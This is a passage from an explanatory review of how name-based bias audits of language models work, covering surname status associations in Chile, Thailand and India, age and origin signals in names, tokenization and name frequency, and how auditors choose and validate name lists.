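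The claim that class explains the whole gap has much less evidence behind it. Its best support is one experiment that mixed up Black and Hispanic applicants and differed from the original in many other ways. Abel and Burger's results count against it, because perceived race still mattered a great deal after adjusting for education and when the names were the same. The most likely explanation is that employers responded to both race and class, but these studies don't show how much each contributed to the 3.2-point gap. Measuring that would require an audit that varied the two independently, and Simonsohn wrote in 2016 that he didn't think anyone had run one.

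Even if an experiment could perfectly separate the effects of race and social class, its results would apply only to people with names like those it used. Gaddis found that just 18.9 percent of Black children born in New York State between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did. Many of the others had names like Anthony or Kayla, and an experiment that uses Lakisha and Jamal does not measure how employers would treat them.

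## Family status, age and origin: what language models infer from a name

Researchers know more about what people infer from names than about whether employers act on those inferences. An auditor can study both in a language model by asking it about a surname and then having it score an application under that surname. The first test measures the model's associations with the surname, and the second measures its decisions. A model could associate a surname with expensive private schools and still score every application on the evidence, so an auditor who measured only associations would report a bias that did not affect any applicant's score. A model could also give no associations when asked about a surname and still give lower scores to applications under it.

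### Elite surnames in Chile

Surnames are a strong indicator of social class in Santiago. Naim Bro and Marcelo Mendoza used records on more than four million residents to map the links between surnames, and found that those of the wealthy formed a distinct cluster, concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* builds on that work. It uses ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones with no particular status to test whether eight language models link the elite surnames to high status and whether this changes their decisions.

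To measure association, the researcher asked each model what kind of university a person with a given surname might have attended. The model divided 100 probability points among more and less prestigious kinds, and then did the same for secondary schools. The association score is the average number of points given to the high-status options. To measure decisions, the researcher invented 192 applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each model scored the same evidence with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name. The eight models gave 8,256 usable responses across all the tests.

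| Model | Association: elite minus common (points) | Association: elite minus rare (points) | Decision: elite minus common (standard deviations) | Equivalent within 0.10? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 61.9 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 49.9 | +0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | 43.3 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | 45.4 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 39.3 | +0.031 | Yes |
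| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 8.8 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 10.5 | +0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | 7.9 | −0.034 | No |

Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones. Elite surnames are also unusual, so a model that assumed any unfamiliar surname belonged to a distinguished family would score them above common ones even if it had learned nothing about class in Chile. But elite surnames also scored above the rare surnames in all eight models, by about the same margin. So the models had probably learned something about these particular elite surnames, although the ten rare surnames could still differ from the ten elite ones in other ways, such as the language they come from.

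The researcher also ran a version in which the models could answer that a surname was not enough information. Gemini 3.6 Flash guessed for every elite surname and declined for every common or rare one. Four other models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, declined every time. GPT-5.4 Mini had shown a 41-point difference when it had to answer, so a model's refusal to guess is poor evidence that it has no association.

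The strong associations had little effect on decisions. Five models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, fixed in advance, so any effect of an elite surname was probably smaller than that. For Qwen 3.7 Max, the margin is about 1.7 score points. The results for the two GPT models were too imprecise to pass, but neither showed a detectable advantage for elite surnames. Llama 4 Maverick scored elite surnames 0.15 points higher, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Even if none of the eight models had a real effect, the chance of at least one such result would be about one in three.

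Models with stronger associations didn't reliably show larger effects on decisions. The correlation was 0.20, but with only eight models the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Among 80 combinations of a model and a pair of surnames, it was 0.07. These correlations would be hard to interpret even with more models, because most decision effects are so close to zero that the differences between them are largely noise. The top two rows of the table are better evidence, because Gemini and Claude had the strongest associations but an elite surname made practically no difference to their scores.

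The design of the task may have limited the surname's influence. Each applicant came with four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main prompt specified how much weight to give each. Gemini's scores followed that formula almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The researcher also tried a version without the weights, and again found no difference between elite and common surnames that was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But a recruiter's prompt could be much vaguer than either version. The researcher had planned to repeat the runs and try an English-language version, but cancelled both because spending had exceeded a preset limit of $6.75 by 35 cents.

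Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants with surnames lower than those with nameless files, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. An auditor who compared only elite surnames with nameless files would have reported a penalty for elite families.

### When the surname is the only evidence

In *Algorithmic Inheritance*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) found a closer connection between a model's associations with a name and its decisions. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rate American and Thai surnames from 0 to 10 on qualities such as wealth and intelligence, and on suitability for outcomes such as an executive job or a loan. Some surnames came from the Forbes lists of the richest people, others came from well-known dynasties or, in Thailand, from families with royal connections, and the rest were common surnames.

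Compared with common surnames, dynastic surnames raised perceived wealth by 2.2 points in the United States and 0.7 in Thailand, and perceived intelligence by 0.4 and 0.7 points respectively. The effects on recommendations were smaller and not always positive. A dynastic surname raised the recommendation for an executive job by 0.14 points in Thailand but lowered the recommendation for an entry-level job by 0.57 points in the United States, perhaps because the model treats people from rich families as unlikely to want such jobs.

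Surnames that the model rated as more intelligent also got stronger recommendations for executive jobs. Each extra point of perceived intelligence went with a recommendation score 0.53 points higher for American surnames and 0.16 points higher for Thai ones. The intelligence rating may not have caused the stronger recommendation, since a general bias in favour of a surname could raise both.

The model based these ratings on a surname alone. Pataranutaporn and colleagues then added short profiles listing grades, honours and skills. With a weak profile, the effect of a Thai dynastic surname on perceived intelligence fell from 0.66 points to 0.09, and with a strong profile they could no longer detect an effect of dynastic surnames in either country. This may explain why the Chilean surnames mattered so little, since every applicant in that experiment had relevant evidence. But the two studies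 used different models and countries, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also respelled the surnames, usually by changing a letter, to test whether resembling an elite surname was enough to bring an advantage. Respelled Thai dynastic surnames raised perceived intelligence by 0.51 points, compared with 0.66 for the real ones. The resemblance may explain this, or the model may give higher intelligence ratings to people with any unfamiliar Thai surname. The respelled surnames did much worse on recommendations, and in the United States they were more often a disadvantage than an advantage.

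### Caste in India

Roy and colleagues, whose hiring audit found no significant link between caste surnames and scores, also asked the same four models to invent names for people in various occupations. Only 8 to 11 percent of the invented surnames came from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which make up about 29 percent of India's population. The models therefore seem to associate the occupations mainly with other groups. However, the population share is a rough comparison, because the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes may hold a smaller share of these jobs.

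As in Chile, one test showed an association and the other showed no average effect on decisions. The evidence on decisions is weaker here because Roy and colleagues report no significant difference but don't report an equivalence test.

In a separate test in the same audit, unrelated to caste, Roy and colleagues used 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people, and divided each group by gender to make ten groups of 40. They compared the scores of every pair of groups, both on complete résumés and on versions missing three required qualifications. All 29 significant differences were in Nemotron-3-Ultra's scores. On one surgeon's résumé, its median score was 78 for Hispanic men's names and 85 for South Asian women's names.

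Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, also tested caste, using transcripts of practice job interviews with 100 Indian students. They changed the names in the transcripts to suggest different castes, regions and genders, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate the speakers on qualities such as employability. None of the changes had a significant effect. However, the researchers had instructed the models in the scoring prompt to act as a recruiter and not speculate about the candidate's identity or background. The result may not carry over to employers' prompts that lack such an instruction.

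### Names that sound old or young

First names go in and out of fashion, so they can suggest a person's age. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs*, took 117 American names from a survey in which people guessed the age of someone with each name. They kept names that people associated with someone under 30, such as Cayden, or over 45, such as Donald. They then asked six models to choose between two candidates for a job, telling the models that both had the same gender, race, qualifications and experience.

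All six models usually preferred the older-sounding name for jobs in which the median worker is over 45, such as chief executive. For jobs in which the median worker is under 30, such as cashier, five of the six usually preferred the younger-sounding name. The sixth, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, favoured older-sounding names for every kind of job. Each model's preference was statistically significant in 25 to 29 of the 30 occupations.

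Kamruzzaman and Kim repeated the test with names grouped by the actual average age of their bearers, according to birth records, and the pattern weakened. For names whose age group people tend to misjudge, the pattern disappeared, and the models leaned towards the younger group whatever the job. The models thus seem to respond more to how old a name sounds than to the actual age of the people who have it. An auditor who matches two lists of names by average birth year may still have one list that sounds older.

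The format exaggerates how much the age suggested by a name would matter in practice. The prompt described two identical candidates and required a choice, so the models had little besides the name to choose by. The results show which candidate the models prefer, but not whether that preference would outweigh even one year of experience. In this respect, the test is closer to a measure of association than to résumé scoring, although the prompt is about hiring.

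Kamruzzaman and Kim asked models to explain their choices. Google's Gemma preferred Donald to Hunter as chief executive, and its explanation was that names like Donald suggest an older generation and therefore more experience. Qwen chose Patsy over Alexus as a property manager, and the reason it gave was that Patsy was the more established name. Such explanations don't reliably reveal what caused a choice, but Qwen's suggests that familiarity might account for some of the apparent effect of age.

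The ages that names suggest could easily distort an audit of race. Abel and Burger's participants tended to assume that workers they took to be Black were younger, mostly because of the particular names. If a model associates the names with age in the same way, a list of Black-associated names will do worse in jobs with an older workforce and better in jobs with a younger one, even if the model doesn't respond to race. The same two lists could then produce gaps in opposite directions for managers and waiters.

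Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five small models sentences with a blank and asked which of two names fitted better. The names came from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s, and the sentences described events such as a 45th birthday or starting high school. From 300,000 responses, they estimated how much a name's age affected its chance of being chosen, compared with its gender, popularity and racial association.

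Four of the five models leaned towards 1980s names. That isn't necessarily bias, because many of the sentences describe adults and someone born in the 2010s is at most sixteen, so the older name is a sensible guess for a person filling out a tax return. The more troubling sentences describe adults and also carry a stereotype. For example, Mistral's model was more likely than usual to choose a woman's name for someone who had recently fought with their spouse.

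Gender had the largest effect of the four traits, followed by age, popularity and race. All five models favoured women's names and more popular names. Three leaned towards White-associated names, while the other two leaned very slightly the other way. The order of the two names mattered more than any of these traits. The models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to choose the first name as the second. Bhetwal and colleagues randomised the order, so it shouldn't have favoured any group. They acknowledge that their test mainly measures associations and doesn't resemble a real decision.

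### Traditional and Anglicised names

A name can suggest where someone's family came from and how long ago they arrived. Gaddis and the sociologist Raj Ghoshal tried to separate these signals in an experiment on young Americans looking for a roommate. According to Elon University's *Millennials and race*, they sent three emails in reply to each of 1,500 Craigslist advertisements in and around Boston, Chicago and Philadelphia. Every email came from a fictitious woman with a college education and a full-time job. Some of the Asian and Hispanic women had a traditional first name and surname, while others had the same kind of surname but a first name more common among White Americans. Atlanta Black Star lists Mindy and Wendy among these first names, and Chang, Singh and Hernandez among the surnames.

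White-associated names drew the most replies and Black-associated names the fewest. Asian and Hispanic women with traditional names also got far fewer replies than White women, but those with Anglicised first names did nearly as well as White women. According to Atlanta Black Star, an Anglicised first name improved the response by as much as 18 percent. Gaddis and Ghoshal conclude that people discriminate against those who seem to be recent immigrants. A surname like Chang still suggests Chinese descent when paired with an Anglicised first name like Mindy, but some readers may have noticed only the first name. If so, the Anglicised names did better partly because they were weaker signals of ethnicity.

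In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) made a similar comparison with GPT-4o-mini. They combined first names and surnames into 45,000 full names and asked the model to predict a student's school maths score from the name alone. The table shows the average predictions for students with traditional first names and those with White-associated ones.

| Surname | Boys, traditional first name | Boys, White-associated first name | Girls, traditional first name | Girls, White-associated first name |
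|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chinese | 86.1 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| Indian | 83.2 | 81.7 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Thai | 80.8 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 84.3 |
| Hispanic | 80.8 | 80.9 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| White | – | 81.2 | – | 85.0 |

An Anglicised first name raised the prediction for Thai girls by 1.8 points and lowered it for Chinese boys by 2.1. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo suggest that it helps some students escape a negative stereotype and deprives others of a positive one. The figures also fit a simpler description, a shift towards the prediction for White students of the same gender. This happened in six of the eight comparisons, and the two exceptions were no more than 0.3 points. The roommate experiment showed the same shift, which could only help there because White women received the most replies. The model predicted higher maths scores for Chinese boys than for White boys, so the shift lowered the prediction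 for Chinese boys.

GPT-4o-mini also suggested hourly pay for a research assistant from the name alone. For boys' names, the suggestions ranged from $17.90 for Thai names to $20.40 for Chinese names. In all five groups, the model predicted higher school maths scores for girls than for boys but suggested lower pay for them, though the pay difference for Thai names was not significant. An auditor who inferred pay from the predicted scores would therefore have got the direction of the gender pay gap wrong.

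A model can also tailor its advice to a person's presumed origin without judging their merit. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 900 names from 30 cultures to study how a user's name changes models' suggestions about matters such as food, clothing and rituals. Korean, Russian and Indian names had strong effects, while Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had weak ones, perhaps because many of those names are also common in other countries. Pawar and colleagues point out that a chatbot may have a user's name stored from earlier conversations, even if the request doesn't mention it. Some users may welcome advice adapted to their background, but a name is a poor guide to how a person lives. A hiring audit wouldn't detect these assumptions, because a model that scores every résumé evenly could still make them when it gives advice.

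Origin is also hard to separate from religion, since a Moroccan name, for example, may suggest that a person is Muslim. One solution is to use several names from the same country that differ in how religious they sound. *Different names, different discrimination?* did this in 3,753 paired tests of the rental market in Flanders, with Moroccan and Polish names that also differed in the social class and education they suggested. Neither Rao and colleagues nor Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo varied religion separately from origin in their tests of language models.

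A candidate's origin may affect a model's score even when the file contains no name. Before testing names, Rao and colleagues replaced the names and places in the transcripts with placeholders and compared the Indian students' transcripts with 100 from people in the United Kingdom and Ireland. The Indian transcripts got lower scores on all four qualities rated, and adjusting for vocabulary, sentence length and readability didn't remove the difference. Some of the difference may reflect what the candidates had to say, because the Indian volunteers were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the others were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to describe.

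## How common a name is and how the model splits it into tokens

A language model may process Emily as one token and Emilee as two, "Emi" and "lee", an example from *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026). An employer would see two spellings of the same name. Black-associated names are on average rarer than White-associated names in the text that models learn from, and tokenizers split them more often. A difference in audit results between the two groups of names could therefore come from rarity or tokenization.

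Before training a language model, developers use a large sample of text to build the vocabulary of its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, the vocabulary starts with single characters. The method then repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the sample and adds the result as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Emily occurs often enough to become a single token, but Emilee doesn't, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter tokens.

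During training, the model learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The embedding for "Emily" reflects the texts in which that name appears. If "Emilee" is split into "Emi" and "lee", the embeddings for those pieces also reflect every other word that contains them, and the model has to combine them each time it processes the name. The model has fewer examples of a rare name to learn from and usually receives it in pieces. Names are split mostly because they are rare, so it is hard to tell which of these two factors matters.

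### Early findings

Very common names can cause problems too. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) tested early language models on first names shared by people in the news. Given only the name Donald, the largest version of GPT-2 put a 71 percent probability on "Trump" as the next word. After a sentence introducing Donald as the speaker's best friend, the probability was still 34 percent. The model's continuations of "Donald is a" were also more negative than average.

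Shwartz and colleagues swapped the names of two people in short question-and-answer passages. This changed one model's answers 10 percent of the time on average, but 35 percent of the time when one of the names was Hillary. Models trained on a different task, with many examples of names used generically, were almost unaffected. An audit that avoids rare names may still be confounded if some of the common ones are shared with a famous person.

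Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted how often 3,757 American first names appeared in reconstructions of the text used to train four early models. In the largest reconstruction, the median White man's name appeared about 163,000 times and the median Black woman's name about 17,000 times. BERT, an early Google model, had a single token for 62 percent of White men's names and 8 percent of Black women's. Across the four models, the correlation between a name's frequency and having a single token ranged from 0.63 to 0.84.

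They also measured how close each name was to pleasant and unpleasant words in the models' internal representations. In BERT, rarer minority names were closer to the unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. But the correlation vanished when they used a shorter list of words, and GPT-2 showed no correlation with either list. This is weak evidence that rarity by itself gives a name bad associations. Frequency can still distort a measure of racial bias. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) found that the bias in embeddings predicted racial animus only through name frequency.

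Another of Wolfe and Caliskan's results held in all four models. When they put every name into the same 1,000 sentences from Reddit, the representation of a rare name changed less from one sentence to the next than that of a common name. They concluded that the models were overfitting, meaning that they relied on the few contexts in which a rare name had appeared in training. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in a second measurement that had supported this conclusion, of how much a name's representation changes between layers of the model, and found no significant link with frequency after correcting it. The bug didn't affect the result about sentences. That result raises the possibility that a good résumé helps a candidate less if their name is rare, but the experiment didn't test any decisions.

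Neither of these studies could show whether the split matters once race and gender are equal. An and Rudinger (2023) addressed this in *Nichelle and Nancy* with multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, in which the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's name. They generated about 4.8 million questions and recorded, for each name, how often wrong answers containing a particular word misled the model. For example, when the person in the question was called Nichelle, 183 of 5,457 wrong answers containing the word "violent" misled it. Each name's profile consisted of these rates for several hundred words.

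Researchers grouped 686 names by race, gender and number of tokens, and tested whether a simple classifier could tell two groups apart from the names' profiles. If the model treated both groups alike, the classifier would be right about half the time. For BERT, it was right nearly every time for almost all pairs of groups, including pairs that differed only in race and pairs that differed only in number of tokens. GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, showed the same pattern more weakly.

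So race and token count each have an effect that the other doesn't explain away. But An and Rudinger did not hold frequency constant, and single-token names are more frequent, so the apparent effect of the split may be an effect of frequency. The classifier also shows only that a model treats two groups differently, not which group is better off or by how much.

### Which names get a single token

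Nayeem and Rafiei studied newer models with a method they call NameTrace. They ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register and state baby-name records through the tokenizers of 12 models. Some models share a tokenizer, so there were eight distinct patterns. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all of them.

The group comparison included only 7,469 names that were fairly common in Florida and clearly associated with one race and one gender. Among these, 17.6 percent of Black-associated names and 47.2 percent of White-associated names were a single token in at least one tokenizer. The differences were larger when the names were also separated by gender.

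| Names | Women's, at least one tokenizer | Men's, at least one tokenizer | Women's, all 12 | Men's, all 12 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 35.1% | 64.8% | 5.0% | 14.9% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 35.6% | 57.3% | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| Hispanic | 16.7% | 37.5% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Black | 12.1% | 25.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

The figures for "at least one tokenizer" overstate how often any particular model receives a name as a single token. They also count unusual forms, such as a name in lower case. GPT-5's tokenizer has 13,575 single-token names if we count every form, but 6,769 if we count only the capitalised form after a space, which is how a name normally appears in a sentence.

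Some of the difference between groups could come from how common or how long the names are. Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for both in a regression that predicts whether a name is a single token in at least one tokenizer.

| Comparison | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| One standard deviation more common (log scale) | 2.94 | 2.74–3.15 |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.51 | 0.48–0.55 |
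| Men's names against women's | 3.36 | 2.98–3.78 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander against White | 1.55 | 1.26–1.91 |
| Hispanic against White | 0.47 | 0.41–0.55 |
| Black against White | 0.42 | 0.36–0.50 |

The odds of having a single token are the probability of having one divided by the probability of not having one. If a White-associated name has a 50 percent chance, its odds are 1. A Black-associated name with the same gender association, frequency and length then has odds of 0.42, or a probability of about 30 percent (0.42 ÷ 1.42). An odds ratio of 0.42 therefore doesn't mean that the name is 42 percent as likely to have a single token. Without adjusting for gender association, frequency and length, the percentages for the two groups give an odds ratio of about 0.24, so those factors account for part of the difference, but much of it remains.

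Much of the remaining difference is probably still due to frequency. The regression adjusts for how many people in Florida have a name, but a tokenizer's vocabulary depends on how often the name occurs in text. Two names with 500 bearers each can appear on the web at very different rates, and Wolfe and Caliskan's counts suggest that Black women's names appear rarely. Some names are also single tokens because they have another meaning, such as Virginia, which is also a state.

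### Measuring the effect inside a model

Nayeem and Rafiei next tested whether the split changes what a model computes. They made 200 pairs of names, 25 from each of the eight groups in the first table. One name in each pair is a single token in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, three families of openly available models, and the other takes two or three tokens. The two names have the same racial and gender associations and are closely matched on length and on frequency in Florida.

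Each prompt gave the model a role, a name and a short file, and asked for one adjective to describe the named person. The roles involved awarding fellowships, screening applicants for a software internship, judging how urgently a patient needed attention, and reviewing business loans. The evidence in the file was strong, borderline or weak.

A model processes a prompt through a series of layers. Researchers can take the partial result at a middle layer and calculate which adjectives it favours at that point. The NameTrace score is a weighted sum over a short list of adjectives:

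score = sum of (probability of adjective × weight of adjective).

For hiring, "competent" has a weight of 2.92, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. Moving one percentage point of probability from "lacking" to "competent" therefore raises the score by about 0.06. In the medical task a high score means greater concern, so "worried" has a positive weight and "healthy" a negative one.

Nayeem and Rafiei used half the pairs to choose the adjectives and the layers, and the other half to measure the gap. In the table, a positive number means the single-token name scored higher. The last column shows the same score measured at the model's output, the final step before it produces a word.

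| Task | Qwen | Llama | Ministral | Average, middle layer | Average, output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fellowship | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Medical concern | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Lending | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

At the middle layers, single-token names scored higher on average in all four tasks and within each of the eight groups. But Qwen accounts for more than 90 percent of every average gap, and the other two models' gaps are close to zero. Qwen's lending gap also changed in a later analysis that used eight models, a different layer and a slightly different list of adjectives. It was −0.07 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

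The output column matters more for an audit. In the hiring results, names split into several tokens drew slightly more favourable adjectives than single-token names, and the same was true of seven of the eight models in the larger analysis. The middle layers alone would have suggested the opposite, that a split name hurts a job applicant. However, these results cover only the adjectives used to describe applicants, not decisions about whom to interview.

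The middle-layer gaps do not come from a few odd names. Across 36 combinations of model, task and strength of evidence, the gap in one half of the pairs predicted the gap in the other half with a correlation of 0.99. Part of this correlation arises because Qwen's gaps are large in both halves. But when Nayeem and Rafiei shuffled the predictions among tasks and evidence levels within each model, the typical error was about four times as large.

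They also tested whether the internal differences they were measuring could affect a choice. For each model, they found the direction in its internal representations that separates favourable adjectives from unfavourable ones. They pushed the single-token name's representation in the favourable direction and the split name's in the unfavourable direction, had the model choose between the two candidates, then repeated the test with the directions reversed. The probability of choosing the single-token name differed between the two conditions by about 15 percentage points in Qwen and Llama and 9 in Ministral. Pushing in unrelated or random directions had less effect in Qwen and Llama, but in Ministral this contrast was clear only at a slightly earlier layer.

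The intervention shows that this kind of information affects the model's choice, but not that splitting a name into tokens does. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention, which may not match the natural difference between Emily and Emilee.

The matched pairs also do not prove that the split causes the middle-layer gaps. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they could not observe how often each name appeared in the training data. This is a serious weakness in the matching, because a name usually gets its own token by appearing often in text. If two names are equally common among Florida voters but only one has its own token, that one probably appeared more often in the training data. The paired names may therefore still differ in frequency, which the matching was supposed to equalise. A cleaner test would give a model the same name twice, once as a single token and once split into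 several, although the split version would have been rare in training.

### When the two lists differ in rarity

Two other studies looked at whether popularity or token count affects a model's choices, though only among common names. In Bhetwal and colleagues' tests, small models tended to choose the more popular of two names, but a name's token count had no visible relationship with how often they chose it.

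Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, tested whether popularity could explain why models prefer one group's names over another's. They asked 11 models to choose one of twenty equally able employees by name, ten with names from mainland China and ten with names from Taiwan. Most of the models favoured the Taiwanese names. That preference hardly changed when the researchers matched the names on popularity in each region, and for most models, how often a name appeared on the web was not significantly related to how often they chose it.

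The characters used to write a name did seem to matter. Taiwan uses traditional Chinese characters and the mainland uses simplified ones, and one model chose the surname Chen more often in its traditional form. Lyu and colleagues suggest that preferences for particular characters, and differences in how tokenizers handle the two scripts, may explain part of the gap. But they drew names from lists of the 200 or so most common in each region, so they can't rule out an effect for names that are actually rare.

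As with class or age, the gap that token splitting produces equals the difference between the lists' shares of split names multiplied by the effect of a split on the score. In the NameTrace figures, the shares for Black- and White-associated names differ by about 30 percentage points. If a model deducted one point for every split name, lists like these would show a gap of 0.3 points, and a 3-point gap would require a 10-point deduction. But auditors often use short, hand-picked lists. If one list had only single-token names and the other only split names, a 3-point deduction would be enough to produce the same 3-point gap.

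The direction of rarity's effect is also uncertain. Rarity could exaggerate a penalty against Black-associated names, but it could hide one if models favour split names in hiring, and the output scores give slight evidence that they do. In the Chilean study, however, which included rare surnames as a control, Qwen 3.7 Max scored these lower than common ones. An auditor therefore can't correct for rarity by assuming that it always shifts scores in the same direction.

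Comparing common and rare names within the same racial group, using the audit's own model and files, directly tests whether rarity explains a racial gap. Testing only White-associated names may not be enough. In the NameTrace hiring task, the middle-layer gap between single-token and split names was 0.10 for Black-associated names and 0.07 for White-associated names, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. If rarity makes little difference in either group, it is unlikely to explain the racial gap.

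Nayeem and Rafiei recommend checking how each model's tokenizer divides the names, then either balancing the lists or reporting results separately for single-token and split names. A list balanced for one model may not be balanced for another. An and Rudinger point out, for example, that Nancy is one token in BERT but two in GPT-2. Restricting the audit to single-token names would exclude at least 88 percent of the Black women's names in the NameTrace sample. The remaining names might signal race less strongly, and the audit would miss any penalty that falls only on split names.

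## Choosing the names

An auditor who tries to balance several traits at once may be left with very few names, so it makes sense to start with thousands of candidates and narrow them down in stages. Researchers have often skipped this work. Of the 89 correspondence studies that Gaddis reviewed, only 17.5 percent had tested how people perceived the names, and 10 percent did not explain how the names were chosen.

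### Drawing candidates from records

The Social Security Administration publishes yearly counts of American babies given each name since 1880, which auditors can use to check how common a name is and when it was popular. The counts don't include race, so auditors need other records for that. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) gives the racial make-up of 4,250 first names, based on mortgage applications from 2007 and 2010 in which applicants had stated their race. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) does the same for about 136,000 first names and 338,000 surnames, using voter registers from six Southern states.

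Mortgage applicants and Southern voters are not typical of the whole country. A better national source appeared in April 2026, when the U.S. Census Bureau announced counts of first names by race and Hispanic origin in *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). The full files cover 53,615 first names and 156,621 surnames that each occur at least 100 times, according to the Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026).

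The auditor then sets the minimum share of a name's bearers who must belong to one group. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, set it at 90 percent for White, Hispanic and Asian first names. They lowered it to 80 percent for Black-associated first names and 45 percent for Black-associated surnames, because fewer of these names reach 90 percent.

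The meaning of such a threshold depends on who is in the records. Suppose a name is r times as common among Black people as among White people. If we ignore other groups, the share of its bearers who are Black is

share = (r × B) ÷ (r × B + W),

where B and W are the percentages of Black and White people in the records. Tzioumis's sample is 4.2 percent Black and 82.3 percent White, so a name has to be about 78 times as common among Black people to reach 80 percent. In the Southern voter registers, which are 21.8 percent Black and 62.8 percent White, it only has to be about 12 times as common. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues took their first names from Tzioumis's list, so their Black-associated names are more distinctive than the 80 percent figure suggests.

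An auditor can avoid this problem by setting the threshold on r itself or on Fryer and Levitt's index, which equals r ÷ (r + 1). Rosenman and colleagues publish how common each name is within each racial group, so r is easy to calculate from their data.

Choosing names also requires a minimum count to exclude the rarest ones. Rosenman and colleagues combined seven voter registers per state and kept names with at least 25 entries. A voter who was registered throughout the period appears seven times, so 25 entries may represent only four people. More than 40 percent of the first names on their list have fewer than 50 entries.

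### Checking how people perceive the names

The race readers infer from a name may not match birth records. Researchers have used Jasmine as a Black-associated name, although only a third of the Jasmines in New York's birth records had Black mothers. When Gaddis paired first names with surnames common among Black Americans, fewer than 65 percent of respondents thought Jasmine was Black, compared with more than 95 percent for Jamal, Tanisha and DaShawn.

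Race is one of several perceptions to check. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of perceived race for 1,000 American first names and 21 surnames. For 336 of the first names, they also collected ratings on 26 social and personal characteristics, which varied widely even among names that signal the same race and gender. Two names that both signal a Black woman are therefore not interchangeable. They recommend choosing names that successfully convey race and gender while minimizing other differences between the lists.

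Their database also rates how foreign a name sounds, according to Vohra and Ravikiran, who took the 40 names for their audit from it. This rating is useful because a model might mistake an unfamiliar Black-associated name for an immigrant's. If the model then scored applicants lower for seeming foreign, the result would look like bias against Black applicants.

Crabtree, Kim and colleagues had 4,026 people judge 600 full names on race, income, education and citizenship. Even the most recognisable names were not identified unanimously. Lakisha Jackson was identified as Black 89 percent of the time and Thomas Wagner as White 93 percent of the time. Respondents also thought people with Hispanic-associated names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be American citizens than people with White-associated names. The researchers warn against simply choosing the most distinctive names for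 each race, because those names differ widely in the income, education and citizenship they suggest.

The best source for age is *What Age Is in a Name?* (Johfre 2020), which reports how old 830 Americans thought the bearers of 228 first names were. The averages ran from 16 for Cayden to 66 for Deloris. By these ratings, the White-associated names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment average about 38 years and the Black-associated names about 32, so anyone who reuses those lists is also comparing older-sounding names with younger-sounding ones. Birth records are a poor substitute for these ratings. For example, people tend to guess too young for long-popular names such as Anna and Catherine.

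The databases differ on how strongly names signal class. Johfre's participants saw only weak differences between names in how likely the person's parents were to have gone to college, while other surveys found clear differences in perceived income and class. The questions were different, so an auditor should look for ratings of the trait that might matter to the decision, such as the applicant's own education.

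If the names aren't in any database, a small survey is enough to check what race and gender they signal. *Biases in COVID-19 Medical Resource Dilemmas* asked 100 Americans to guess the race and gender of 31 names, then used 24 that at least 80 percent had guessed correctly. This confirmed the intended signals, but a survey limited to race and gender can't detect whether the names also differ in the class or age they suggest.

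### Asking the model

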